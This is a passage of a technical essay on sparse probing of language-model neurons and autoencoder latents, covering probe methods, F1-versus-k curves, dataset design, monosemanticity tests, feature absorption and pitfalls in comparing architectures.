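None of these methods guarantees the best set, so a poor score might reflect a poor choice of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a good score can be just as ambiguous. They combined two kinds of classifier with several rankings of the 768 entries of a multilingual model's word vectors, including random and reversed rankings. In slightly more than half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer they tested, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking did better than the other classifier with its own supposedly best ranking. The score therefore depended on the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the ranking.

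Gurnee and colleagues address this with optimal sparse probing, which uses an algorithm by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. The problem is to solve

$$\min_{w,b}\; \sum_i \ell(y_i,\, w\cdot a_i + b) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one token and $\gamma$ controls the L2 penalty. Write a choice of neurons as a list $s$ of zeros and ones, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest value of this expression that a probe on those neurons can reach. Bertsimas and colleagues show that $c$ is convex if $s$ may also take values between 0 and 1. A convex function never dips below its tangents, so evaluating one choice $s_t$ puts a limit on all the others:

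$$c(s) \ge c(s_t) + \nabla c(s_t)\cdot(s-s_t)$$

The algorithm evaluates a choice of $k$ neurons, records the tangent there, and finds the choice at which the highest tangent so far is lowest. The height at that point is a lower bound on the value of any set of $k$ neurons. The algorithm then evaluates this new choice, and the added tangent may raise the bound. When the bound equals the best value found so far, the set with that value is provably optimal. In tests by Bertsimas and colleagues, the algorithm found the best set quickly and used much of its running time to raise the bound, so stopping early may still give the best set, only without proof that it is the best. They also used the algorithm to distinguish two types of lung cancer from the activity of 14,858 genes. It was nearly as accurate as the L1 method and used 50 genes instead of 171.

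The guarantee is narrower for the probes of Gurnee and colleagues. They gave the algorithm only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped it after 60 seconds, and it often reached that limit. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs but about 537 million sets of eight, so proving that a set is optimal is realistic only for small $k$. Even a completed proof shows only that the set minimises the penalised loss on the training tokens, not that it gives the best F1 on the test tokens.

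Gurnee and colleagues compared all the methods except adaptive thresholding on held-out data. The scores below are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each concept.

| Method | F1 at k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
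| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-regularised weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

At $k=1$, how the neuron is chosen hardly matters, because there is no combination to search for and one could try every neuron. L1 weights do slightly worse there, probably because the neuron with the largest weight in a joint model isn't necessarily the best one on its own. At $k=8$, L1 weights do best, and the difference of means scores 1.6 points lower.

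The methods may also agree closely because Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer before applying the slower methods. This filter could have removed a precise neuron with small activations, like the one above, before they computed the F-statistic or mutual information. The table therefore shows that the simple method orders its own shortlist well, but gives less evidence about what the shortlist missed.

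Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference of means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for sweeping over many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is necessary. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising layers and neurons, then an optimal one to check the result. Testing 100 concepts in all 32 layers of the largest Pythia model takes 3,200 probes for each $k$. If the runtimes in the table are per probe, as the 60-second limit suggests, that's about 16 minutes with the difference of means and 47 hours with optimal sparse probing, plus the time to run the model. The fast method takes little time compared with the hours of human reading in the SoLU study.

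### Reading the curve of F1 against k

Plotting F1 against $k$ gives a curve for each concept. If the curve starts high and stays flat, a single neuron separates the labelled tokens about as well as many neurons do. If it starts low and climbs steeply over the first few values of $k$, a handful of neurons predict the concept jointly. A long, slow climb means that each extra neuron adds a little information. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they probed for false statements. Performance kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe had picked up a general pattern associated with unexpected words rather than a representation of falsehood.

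Herbst and colleagues take a high score at $k=1$ as a sign that the layer or expert contains a monosemantic neuron for the concept, and a large gap between $k=1$ and higher values as a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues had already described a problem with the second inference, which is that a concept can be a combination of simpler features.

The example with 40 tokens can illustrate this with the same numbers. If the concept is "female footballer", kind A is other women, and kind B is male footballers, then neuron 1 responds to women and neuron 2 to footballers. Both neurons are monosemantic and each feature has its own neuron, but F1 still rises from 0.67 at $k=1$ to 1.0 at $k=2$. A probe can't distinguish this case from two polysemantic neurons that share a concept.

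A concept can also be a union of features. Suppose a layer has no neuron for athletes but has one for each of five sports, and each sport accounts for a fifth of the athletes in the dataset. A probe on one of these neurons has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Adding the other neurons one at a time raises F1 to 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and 1.0 at $k=5$, again without a polysemantic neuron. Researchers can recognise a union by checking which neurons fire together, because only one of the five fires for each athlete. This check doesn't work for the female footballer example, where both neurons fire on every positive token, as they would in superposition.

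The size of a step in the curve may also help show how a concept is spread. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used step size to detect when latents in a sparse autoencoder split one concept. In a typical case of splitting, F1 rose by about 0.08 from $k=1$ to $k=2$ and by less than 0.01 at each later step. Without splitting, every step was below 0.01. The study therefore counted any step above 0.03 as a split, and reported that thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 work well. Nobody has established that the same thresholds suit neurons.

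Small changes in accuracy can also be noise. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes probes with $k$ of 1, 2 and 5. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran these probes five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With five datasets, two single runs at $k=1$ had to differ by 0.035 in accuracy before the difference was reliable, compared with 0.012 at $k=5$. The single-neuron score, which bears most directly on polysemanticity, was therefore the noisier of the two. A version with 113 datasets lowered the threshold at $k=1$ to 0.004, but it also chooses the strength of its penalty by cross-validation, which may explain part of the improvement.

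An averaged curve also hides differences between concepts. An average F1 of 0.83 at $k=1$ could mean that every concept scores about 0.83, or that most concepts have a neuron that detects them almost perfectly and a few have no such neuron. Because researchers usually report the best layer separately for each $k$, neighbouring points on a curve may describe different layers.

### How the dataset shapes the answer

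The score depends heavily on which tokens serve as negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, few will be names of people, so a neuron that responds to any person looks like a politician neuron. If the negatives are the names of other people, that neuron scores poorly, but one that responds to all political content scores well.

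Suppose the dataset has 100 politicians and a neuron fires on every person's name. If the negatives are 100 random tokens, two of which are names, the neuron's precision is 0.98 and its F1 is 0.99. If the negatives are 100 names of other people, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The scores differ only because the negatives differ. Similarly, removing the kind A tokens in the first example would give neuron 1 a perfect score.

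A good probing dataset includes negatives that share obvious properties with the positives. To probe for "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 passages ending in that phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" and a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word and "security", so that recognising one of the two words isn't enough. For verb tense, they took the negatives only from other verbs. For numerators in mathematical text, half of the negatives were denominators and half were random tokens. For facts about people, they read activations only on surnames and used each name at most three times, to keep the probes from relying on first names or a few famous people.

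For concepts that cover many tokens, such as "this passage is in French", researchers must also decide which activations to give the probe. A relevant neuron may not fire on every token, and they rarely know in advance where it will. They commonly give the probe each neuron's average activation over the passage, but this loses information about where the neuron fired. If a quarter of the tokens are nouns, a neuron with an activation of 1 on every French token has the same average as one with an activation of 4 on French nouns and 0 elsewhere, so the probe can't distinguish a French neuron from a French-noun neuron. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs its probes both on averages over up to 64 tokens and on the last token alone, which at least shows how much this choice affects the scores.

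Precision and recall can show how a neuron fails to match a concept. A neuron with high recall and low precision fires on nearly all of the concept's tokens but also on many others, so it may be polysemantic or may represent something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label. When Gurnee and colleagues probed the largest Pythia model for passive verbs, they found a neuron of the first kind, which fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A probe for verbs in general found a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and it's hard to say whether the first has several meanings or one that grammarians haven't named.

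### Using the same labels for different models

Because the labels describe the text rather than the neurons, researchers can reuse them for any model that can process the text. This is a large practical advantage over human judging, which requires people to examine new neurons for each new model. The language test in *Beyond SAEs* uses the same collection of 113 datasets that Chanin used. Reuse also lets researchers compare two models concept by concept, because they can test both on the same positive and negative examples.

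The main obstacle is that models split text into tokens differently. Labels for whole passages, such as a document's language or source, carry over easily between models, but labels for words need realigning. Gurnee and colleagues mapped grammatical labels onto Pythia's tokens character by character, and researchers would have to repeat this for a model with a different tokeniser. In Pythia, "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one, so researchers must decide whether to label the first piece, the last or both.

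Some concepts are properties of tokens, so their positive and negative examples depend on the tokeniser. For the concept "this token consists only of digits", the text "2026" gives one positive example if the tokeniser keeps it whole and four if the tokeniser splits it into single digits. When two models use different tokenisers, a difference in F1 could therefore come from the tokenisers instead of the architectures.

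Even when the tokens match, a dataset may suit one model better than another. Gurnee and colleagues expect larger models to use more specific features. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. The larger model would then score lower at $k=1$ on the concept "all capitals", even if each of its neurons had a clearer meaning.

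## Does a good single-neuron score show that the neuron has one meaning?

A high F1 score at $k=1$ shows that a neuron tracks the concept, but the neuron may also track other things, in which case it isn't monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues take such a score as a sign of a monosemantic neuron, although they also expect some superposition to remain in the models they tested. That inference is safe only if the negative examples cover everything else the neuron might respond to, and no probing dataset comes close to that.

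A thought experiment from Gurnee and colleagues shows that a neuron can get a perfect score and still have two meanings. A layer has 100 neurons, and each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This could work well for the network, because other neurons can indicate whether the text is code or a novel. If we probe for the 100 Python features and take all the negatives from other Python code, each feature's neuron gets an F1 of 1.0 on its own, and the curve of F1 against $k$ is flat. Yet every neuron is polysemantic, and the layer is in superposition, with 200 features in 100 dimensions. If the negatives for each Python feature had included the neuron's romance feature as often as the positives included its Python feature, F1 at $k=1$ would have been 0.67.

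### From a balanced dataset to ordinary text

Even when the negatives are a fair sample of other text, a probing dataset usually contains far more of the concept than ordinary text does. Let $r$ be the share of concept tokens on which a neuron fires, $q$ the share of other tokens on which it fires, and $\pi$ the prevalence of the concept. "Fires" here means that the activation exceeds the probe's threshold. The share of the neuron's firings that fall on the concept is

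$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

The table shows how performance changes with the concept's prevalence for a neuron that fires on 95% of concept tokens and 5% of all others.

| Prevalence of the concept | Share of firings on the concept | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced dataset) | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.04 |

If the concept makes up 1% of ordinary text, about five in six of the neuron's firings are on text without the concept. The balanced score of 0.95 alone does not show this.

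For 90% of its firings to fall on a concept with a prevalence of 1%, the neuron can fire on only about 0.1% of other tokens. On balanced data, such a neuron would have an F1 of 0.974. Balanced F1 therefore differs by only 0.024 between a neuron that fires almost entirely on the concept and one that fires mostly on other things, although this difference is what matters for monosemanticity.

The 16% is a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction. Researchers often choose negatives that resemble the concept, and a neuron may fire on those more often than on ordinary text, which would make the estimate too pessimistic. But such a dataset also leaves out most of the language, so the neuron could fire on many things it doesn't include. The only way to find out is to measure the neuron's activations on a large amount of ordinary text.

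A neuron can also get a perfect score while responding weakly to an unrelated feature, because the probe uses a threshold. If a neuron's activation is 10 on the concept, 2 on an unrelated feature and 0 elsewhere, a probe with a threshold of 6 gets an F1 of 1.0. Weak activations lower the score only when they cross the threshold or overlap with the neuron's activations on the concept. Many neurons in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues responded strongly to one feature and weakly to another.

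### Neurons that track a concept and much else

Gurnee and colleagues found real neurons that had near-perfect scores but many meanings. They probed for 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words, so a model needs to recognise the combination. The negative examples were phrases that shared one of the two words. For each phrase, they found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the negatives.

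They then ran the neurons on much more varied text and found that each one fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model fires on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven" (the beginning of "International Covenant"). On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest firings were on part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe". Someone relying on a probe would have labelled this neuron "prime factors", and someone reading the top examples would probably have labelled it a piece of German spelling, but neither label comes close to covering the range of phrases it fires on.

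The model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that each fire on "social security" and are mostly inactive when only one of its words is present. Each neuron also fires on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens.

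To see why this works, suppose the phrase makes up one token in 100,000, and each of the three neurons fires on the phrase and on 1% of all other tokens. Then only about one in a thousand of each neuron's firings is on the phrase. If the neurons' other firings are independent, all three fire together on only one in a million other tokens, so about 91% of their joint firings are on the phrase. This arrangement suits phrases particularly well because two different two-word phrases can't end on the same token, so the model never has to represent both at full strength at once.

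This is probably superposition, since there are far more phrases and names worth recognising than neurons. But the probing dataset alone would have suggested the opposite. One neuron was nearly enough to separate the phrase from the negatives, because the dataset didn't contain the unrelated phrases that make the other two neurons necessary.

As a control, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each phrase with the 50 best directions in randomly mixed versions of the same activations. The neurons predicted the phrases better, so their high scores aren't just a result of having thousands of directions to choose from. The neurons do track these phrases, but the comparison can't show how many other phrases each neuron tracks.

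Another case is a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. When Gurnee and colleagues counted its activations on ordinary text, paper titles accounted for less than half of them. The F1 was still high because the negatives were random non-title tokens, and almost any other kind of text is rare in a random sample. The remaining activations were on section titles, so this neuron may well have a single meaning, something like "heading", that is broader than the label.

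A count of firings would make both the paper-title neuron and the "prime factors" neuron look impure, but only one of them is clearly polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. They admit that what counts as a shared meaning is currently subjective. Even with a complete list of a neuron's firings, researchers would therefore still have to judge whether those firings share a meaning.

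### The best candidates for monosemantic neurons

The best-supported examples of neurons with one meaning were those that respond to the overall type of text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, mostly in the middle layers. Because they had found these neurons by averaging activations over whole passages, they then recorded the activation on every token to rule out narrower neurons, such as one for French nouns. One neuron in the model with a billion parameters fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

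Even these neurons have exceptions. The French neuron also fires on French names within text in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments, which are ordinary sentences written inside a program. Whether these exceptions count against a single meaning depends on how one defines "French" or "code". Gurnee and colleagues say the neurons appear "genuinely monosemantic" but that this is extremely difficult to prove.

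The hardest part is ruling out a second feature that is very rare. Suppose the French neuron also responds to something that appears once in 10 million tokens. A sample of a million tokens has only about a 10% chance of including it. A sample of 30 million has a 95% chance, but if 1% of the text is French, it also contains 300,000 French tokens, so the three or so unusual activations would barely affect an average. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in text where no French is expected. This makes the unusual activations easier to spot, but someone still has to read them.

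### Does the model use the neuron?

A probe measures a correlation between a neuron and a label. To check whether the neuron affects the model's predictions, researchers can ablate it (fix its activation at zero) and measure how much the model's loss rises. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average. Ablating a French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. Across the neurons they ablated this way, the loss on other kinds of text hardly changed.

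An 8% rise is large for ablating one neuron out of 12,288, and it's strong evidence that the small model uses the neuron for French. The larger model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many, so other neurons may carry much of the same information. Ablating its French neuron could therefore have a much smaller effect, even if that neuron is equally selective. This makes the size of an ablation effect a poor measure of how monosemantic a neuron is, especially when comparing models with different numbers of neurons.

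The lack of damage elsewhere is more relevant to monosemanticity, because removing a polysemantic neuron should also harm predictions that depend on its other features. But harm to predictions that depend on rare features would barely change the average loss over ordinary text. If the ablation raised the loss by half on one token in 100,000, the average would rise by only 0.0005%. The result makes it less likely that the French neuron has another common and important function, but it doesn't rule out a collection of rare ones.

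Ablation can also fail to confirm a neuron's good score. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for people's gender, for their occupation and for whether they were alive, but ablating individual neurons had very little effect when the model classified people by these properties. They suggest that the model may have already computed the property in an earlier layer, so that the neuron only responds to the result, or that several neurons may do the same job, so that the model can do without one of them.

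A neuron's output weights can provide further evidence about its function. Neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lowercase ones, as we would expect if they mark the end of a sentence. But the lowercase tokens they promote most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests the same neurons also help the model write web addresses after a full stop. Looking only at what activates the neurons wouldn't have revealed this second use.

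### Poor scores without superposition

The opposite mistake is to take a low score at $k=1$ as evidence of superposition. The concept may instead be an intersection or a union of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia for simpler features that could combine in either way.

Their example of an intersection is "living female footballer". The model has separate neurons related to being alive, being female and playing football, so a neuron that combines them would add little. A probe would need all three neurons, just as it would need all three "social security" neurons on ordinary text, so the two curves could look alike.

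Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at each neuron separately. Each footballer neuron should score high on its own simpler concept, which should also explain its other firings. For example, the neuron for living people fires on other living people. The "social security" neurons fire on a jumble of unrelated phrases, so no simpler concept would explain their firings. This test requires labels for the simpler concepts, and for many concepts nobody knows in advance what the simpler ones would be.

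The neurons may also be in different layers. If the neuron for being alive is in layer 10 and the one for gender is in layer 14, a probe that reads one layer at a time can't combine them. It could then score poorly at every $k$ tested, even though each feature has its own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues used "athlete" as their example of a union, and found neurons that fire on the names of athletes in particular sports. They then averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, and found that most of the neurons respond to anything connected with their sport. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seems to be a neuron for Canada. A probe for "athlete" would therefore combine neurons that are not specific to athletes.

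*A is for Absorption* describes a sparse autoencoder latent that appears to fire on tokens beginning with the letter S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A different latent, specific to "short", carries the first-letter information instead. The paper calls this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

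For the word "short", ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent and ablated it again, the effect was no longer significant. This indicates that the model relied on that component of the latent and not on the rest of its meaning.

Absorption occurs because training penalises these autoencoders for having many active latents, so an autoencoder does better if one latent represents both "short" and "starts with S" than if two latents have to fire. The study reproduced this with four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. The study then made a general feature present in 25% of inputs and a specific feature present in 5%, always alongside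 the general one. The general feature's latent then fired only on the 20% of inputs that had the general feature without the specific one.

A probe for the general feature would find a latent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 would be 0.89. Adding the specific latent would raise it to 1.0. This toy model has more than enough dimensions for all four features, so superposition doesn't explain the shortfall at $k=1$. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty didn't solve the problem in real models. Stronger sparsity tended to produce latents with high precision and low recall, while weaker sparsity tended to produce low precision and high recall. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder the study tested.

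Ordinary language-model training includes no such penalty, so there is no direct reason to expect absorption in neurons. It could still matter for architectures designed to keep few neurons active. SoLU suppresses weaker neurons when another fires strongly, which might favour having a "short" neuron also represent that the word begins with S, while the "S" neuron stays inactive on that word. This is speculation, but it would lower the architecture's $k=1$ score on a probe for words beginning with S, for a reason unrelated to superposition.

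### The dispute over probes on autoencoder latents

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about what a weak sparse probe shows. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They wanted to know whether probes that read a few autoencoder latents would work better on unfamiliar requests than dense probes, which read all of the model's activations at one layer. The unfamiliar requests included new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

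The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, the probes fitted the training examples and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse than the dense probes on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues concluded that current autoencoders don't find the concepts needed for this task, and the team gave further work on autoencoders a lower priority.

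Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to treating this as a test of how well autoencoders decompose activations. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated the activations perfectly into understandable latents "with nothing missing", sparse probes on those latents might not generalise substantially better than dense probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

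Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that the team had based its decision on several failures, not on this experiment alone. He also maintained that the gap implies a failure to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck" (SAEs are sparse autoencoders). The probe can't show which of these explanations is true. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether autoencoders are useful, but it is crucial to someone who wants to know whether the autoencoder has found the model's own features.

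Marks's objection seems right about decomposition, and Smith and colleagues list much the same possibility among their explanations. Harmful intent may not be a function of a few of the model's concepts. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. Dense probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations. The probes trained on the reconstruction had no limit on the number of latents, so the autoencoder must have lost or distorted some relevant information.

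Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar lack of benefit across 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method from a set of ordinary probes and probes on latents. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose probes on latents for only 14 datasets, and including these probes in the set slightly lowered the average test score. Probes on latents also brought no consistent benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

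One commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about this research, says the results are consistent with autoencoders capturing the model's own concepts and not the ones people want. Another objects to using the same layer for every task, because a concept might depend on a few features in one layer and many in another, and choosing the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one.

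Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability is to have people choose or reject latents by what they mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with an AI model judging relevance from written descriptions of the latents. For the phrase "living room", a probe that used only the latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.024 higher on text in another language than a probe with eight latents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a rising curve can also be misread because additional latents, or neurons, can improve a score by picking up accidental patterns in the dataset, even if the concept was never spread over them.

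A reader's comment under the post by Smith and colleagues proposes taking labels from the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. A latent might track something that agrees with the official definition of harmful intent 98% of the time and is closer to what the model uses. Behavioural labels would help with concepts linked to a visible behaviour, but most concepts in an architecture comparison, such as parts of speech, have no equally simple behavioural test.

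### Why a list of concepts can't give the share of polysemantic neurons

Even if a score of 1.0 at $k=1$ did identify a monosemantic neuron, we couldn't estimate how common polysemantic neurons are by probing for a list of concepts. Herbst and colleagues probe for 58 concepts and report the best neuron for each. This identifies at most 58 neurons in a model, and fewer if two concepts share the same best neuron. In a model the size of the largest Pythia, 58 neurons are about 0.01% of the total.

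The probe selects these 58 neurons because they match a concept unusually well, so they are weak evidence about the other neurons. A random sample of 58 would be small but usable. For example, two models might each have 500,000 neurons, with 1,000 monosemantic neurons (0.2%) in one and 400,000 (80%) in the other. If both models have a monosemantic neuron for each of the 58 concepts, both get 58 perfect scores.

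The choice of concepts makes this worse. People tend to label common and useful properties of text, such as parts of speech or programming languages. In the toy models, the most important features kept their own neurons as crowding increased. A list of familiar concepts may therefore concentrate on the features most likely to have dedicated neurons and miss the many rare features that share neurons.

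The list measures the share of its concepts that have a closely matching neuron. This share is useful to someone who wants to find or monitor those concepts, but an architecture could raise it without changing most of its neurons.

To estimate how common polysemantic neurons are, one has to start from the neurons, as the human judges in the SoLU study did. An automatic version could work like this:

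1. Draw a few hundred neurons at random from the whole model.
2. Run the model on ordinary text and sample each neuron's firings, including the weak ones.
3. Label the sampled tokens with a large library of concepts.
4. Find the smallest set of concepts that covers most of the neuron's firings, and check it on new text.
5. Decide whether those concepts are related.

A neuron with 600 of its 1,000 sampled firings on French and 250 on "prime factors" would count as polysemantic. One with 450 on paper titles and 500 on section titles would probably count as having one meaning. If the library covered only 100 of a neuron's firings, the result would be undetermined, since the other 900 might belong to a single feature that nobody has labelled. Counting such neurons as polysemantic would be misleading, so a study would have to report them separately.

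A random sample of 400 neurons would give each share a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Building the library would take the most work. Gurnee and colleagues hope for a large collection of probing datasets, perhaps built with the help of AI, for evaluating new models automatically. Here, each concept would need a method for labelling any text the neuron fires on, because a set of chosen positives and negatives wouldn't be enough. The check on new text is necessary because a large library also creates accidental matches, and 10,000 concepts and 400 neurons make 4 million pairs.

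An average score also depends on how the latents are weighted. Smith and colleagues point out that an autoencoder could have a huge number of latents for specific two-word phrases and a small number of uninterpretable latents that reconstruct everything else. Its average score would be excellent if every latent counted equally, so they recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

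A layer could have 90 monosemantic neurons that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and 10 polysemantic neurons that each fire on half of all tokens. Then 90% of the neurons would be monosemantic, but they would produce less than 2% of the firings.

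## What makes a comparison between two architectures fair?

Suppose single-neuron probes average an F1 of 0.95 on one model and 0.85 on another. Before attributing the gap to architecture, researchers have to account for every other difference between the models and for anything in the scoring that treats them unequally. The best way to control for differences between the models is to train two networks on the same text in the same order, with the same tokeniser and number of training steps, and vary only one design choice. The SoLU models and their baselines came close to this. A learning rate that suits one design may still handicap the other, so giving both designs the same number of tuning attempts is fairer than giving them the same learning rate.

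Large models that differ only in architecture are expensive to train, so researchers often compare published models instead. These usually also differ in training text, tokeniser and training length. The text matters because a model trained on more LaTeX and program code is more likely to dedicate neurons to them, whatever its architecture. Both are among the four categories of concepts that Herbst and colleagues probe. Training length could also change how features are arranged on neurons, but it's hard to say in which direction.

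The seven Pythia models are only partly matched. According to Gurnee and colleagues, they all trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order. But the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, while the one-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of 8,192. The larger model is shallower and wider, so comparing the two to study the effect of size also compares networks of different shapes.

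### Which size should match?

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, because it stores more parameters than it uses on any one token. Take an invented layer with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each, whose router picks 8 experts per token. It stores 65,536 neurons and uses 8,192 of them at a time. A dense layer could match it in several ways:

| Matched on | Neurons in the dense layer | What remains unequal |
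|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 8,192 | The sparse layer stores eight times as many neurons |
| Total parameters | 65,536 | The dense layer does eight times as much computation per token |
| Neuron count | 65,536 | The same, and also the parameters if only one layer is gated |
| Loss | Probably somewhere in between | Both neurons and computation, by smaller factors |

Matching on active parameters favours the sparse model if the score depends on the best neuron for each concept. Suppose each neuron in either layer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a given concept well. The chance that at least one neuron matches it well is then 56% in the dense layer and 99.9% in the sparse layer. The sparse layer would look far more monosemantic, although its neurons are no better on average.

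Matching on total parameters removes this advantage, so it better tests whether routing itself reduces neuron sharing. But the dense model then uses more computation per token and will often predict text better. It may represent more features, or more specific ones that fit the labels less well, and either could lower its single-neuron scores. Herbst and colleagues match on active parameters and add one comparison meant to control for total parameters.

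If only one of the two layers being compared is gated, giving them the same number of neurons leaves them with different numbers of parameters. A gated neuron needs two sets of input weights and one set of output weights, while an ordinary neuron needs one of each. For the same number of parameters, a gated layer therefore has two thirds as many neurons as an ordinary layer.

Matching models on loss lets researchers test which design is easier to interpret at a given level of performance. This is probably what someone choosing a model to deploy wants to know, but it takes extra training to find the size of dense model that reaches the same loss. Loss per token also depends on the tokeniser, so if the models use different tokenisers, researchers need to compare loss per character or per byte.

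None of these rules suits every purpose. A result is more convincing if it holds under two of them than if it holds only under the one that gives the favoured architecture more neurons.

### The best of many candidates

The scoring can favour one model even if the sizes match, for example when only the best layer for each concept is reported. Gurnee and colleagues do this for models with 6 to 32 layers, and Herbst and colleagues also search over every expert. If researchers use the test tokens to pick the best layer or expert, the reported score includes some luck, and more so when there are more candidates to pick from.

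To see how much, imagine that no neuron in either model carries any information about the concept. On $n$ balanced test tokens, a probe's accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The best of $m$ independent candidates then has an expected accuracy of about

$$0.5 + z_m\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

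| Candidates | Test tokens each | Standard deviation | $z_m$ | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,250 | 0.014 | 1.77 | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.041 | 3.24 | 0.63 |

The first row could be a dense model with 16 layers. The second resembles a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts, where each expert receives about an eighth of the same tokens. The second model scores about 10 points higher even though there is no signal in either. About half of that gap comes from having more candidates, and the rest comes from having fewer tokens for each.

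The formula treats candidates as independent. Neighbouring layers often contain similar neurons, and in a dense model all the layers are tested on the same tokens, so the real inflation is smaller than the formula predicts. The inflation also depends on how close the candidates' true accuracies are. If 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.9, the best of them scores about 0.97 on 150 tokens, while the best of 16 such candidates scores about 0.915 on 1,250 tokens. If one candidate is far better than all the others, it is selected almost every time and its score is inflated very little.

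Candidates with the least data are also the most likely to score well by chance. An expert that receives only 20 balanced test tokens has about a 1 in 17 chance of reaching an accuracy of 0.7 or more even if it carries no information. In a model with hundreds of experts, some of those that receive few tokens are likely to rank near the top by luck.

Researchers can fix this by dividing the tokens into three sets. They choose neurons and fit probes on the first, pick the best layer or expert on the second, and report its score on the third. In the example without any signal, the selected layer or expert then scores 0.5 on average, no matter how many candidates were compared. Splitting the tokens leaves fewer for each step, so researchers need more text when a concept rarely appears in the tokens routed to a given expert. Requiring a minimum number of tokens per expert also helps.

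Kantamneni and colleagues followed this rule when choosing among probing methods, and reported scores on separate test data, which averaged 1,945 examples per dataset. They point out that building probes from many autoencoders and keeping the one with the best test score could make autoencoders appear to beat ordinary probes.

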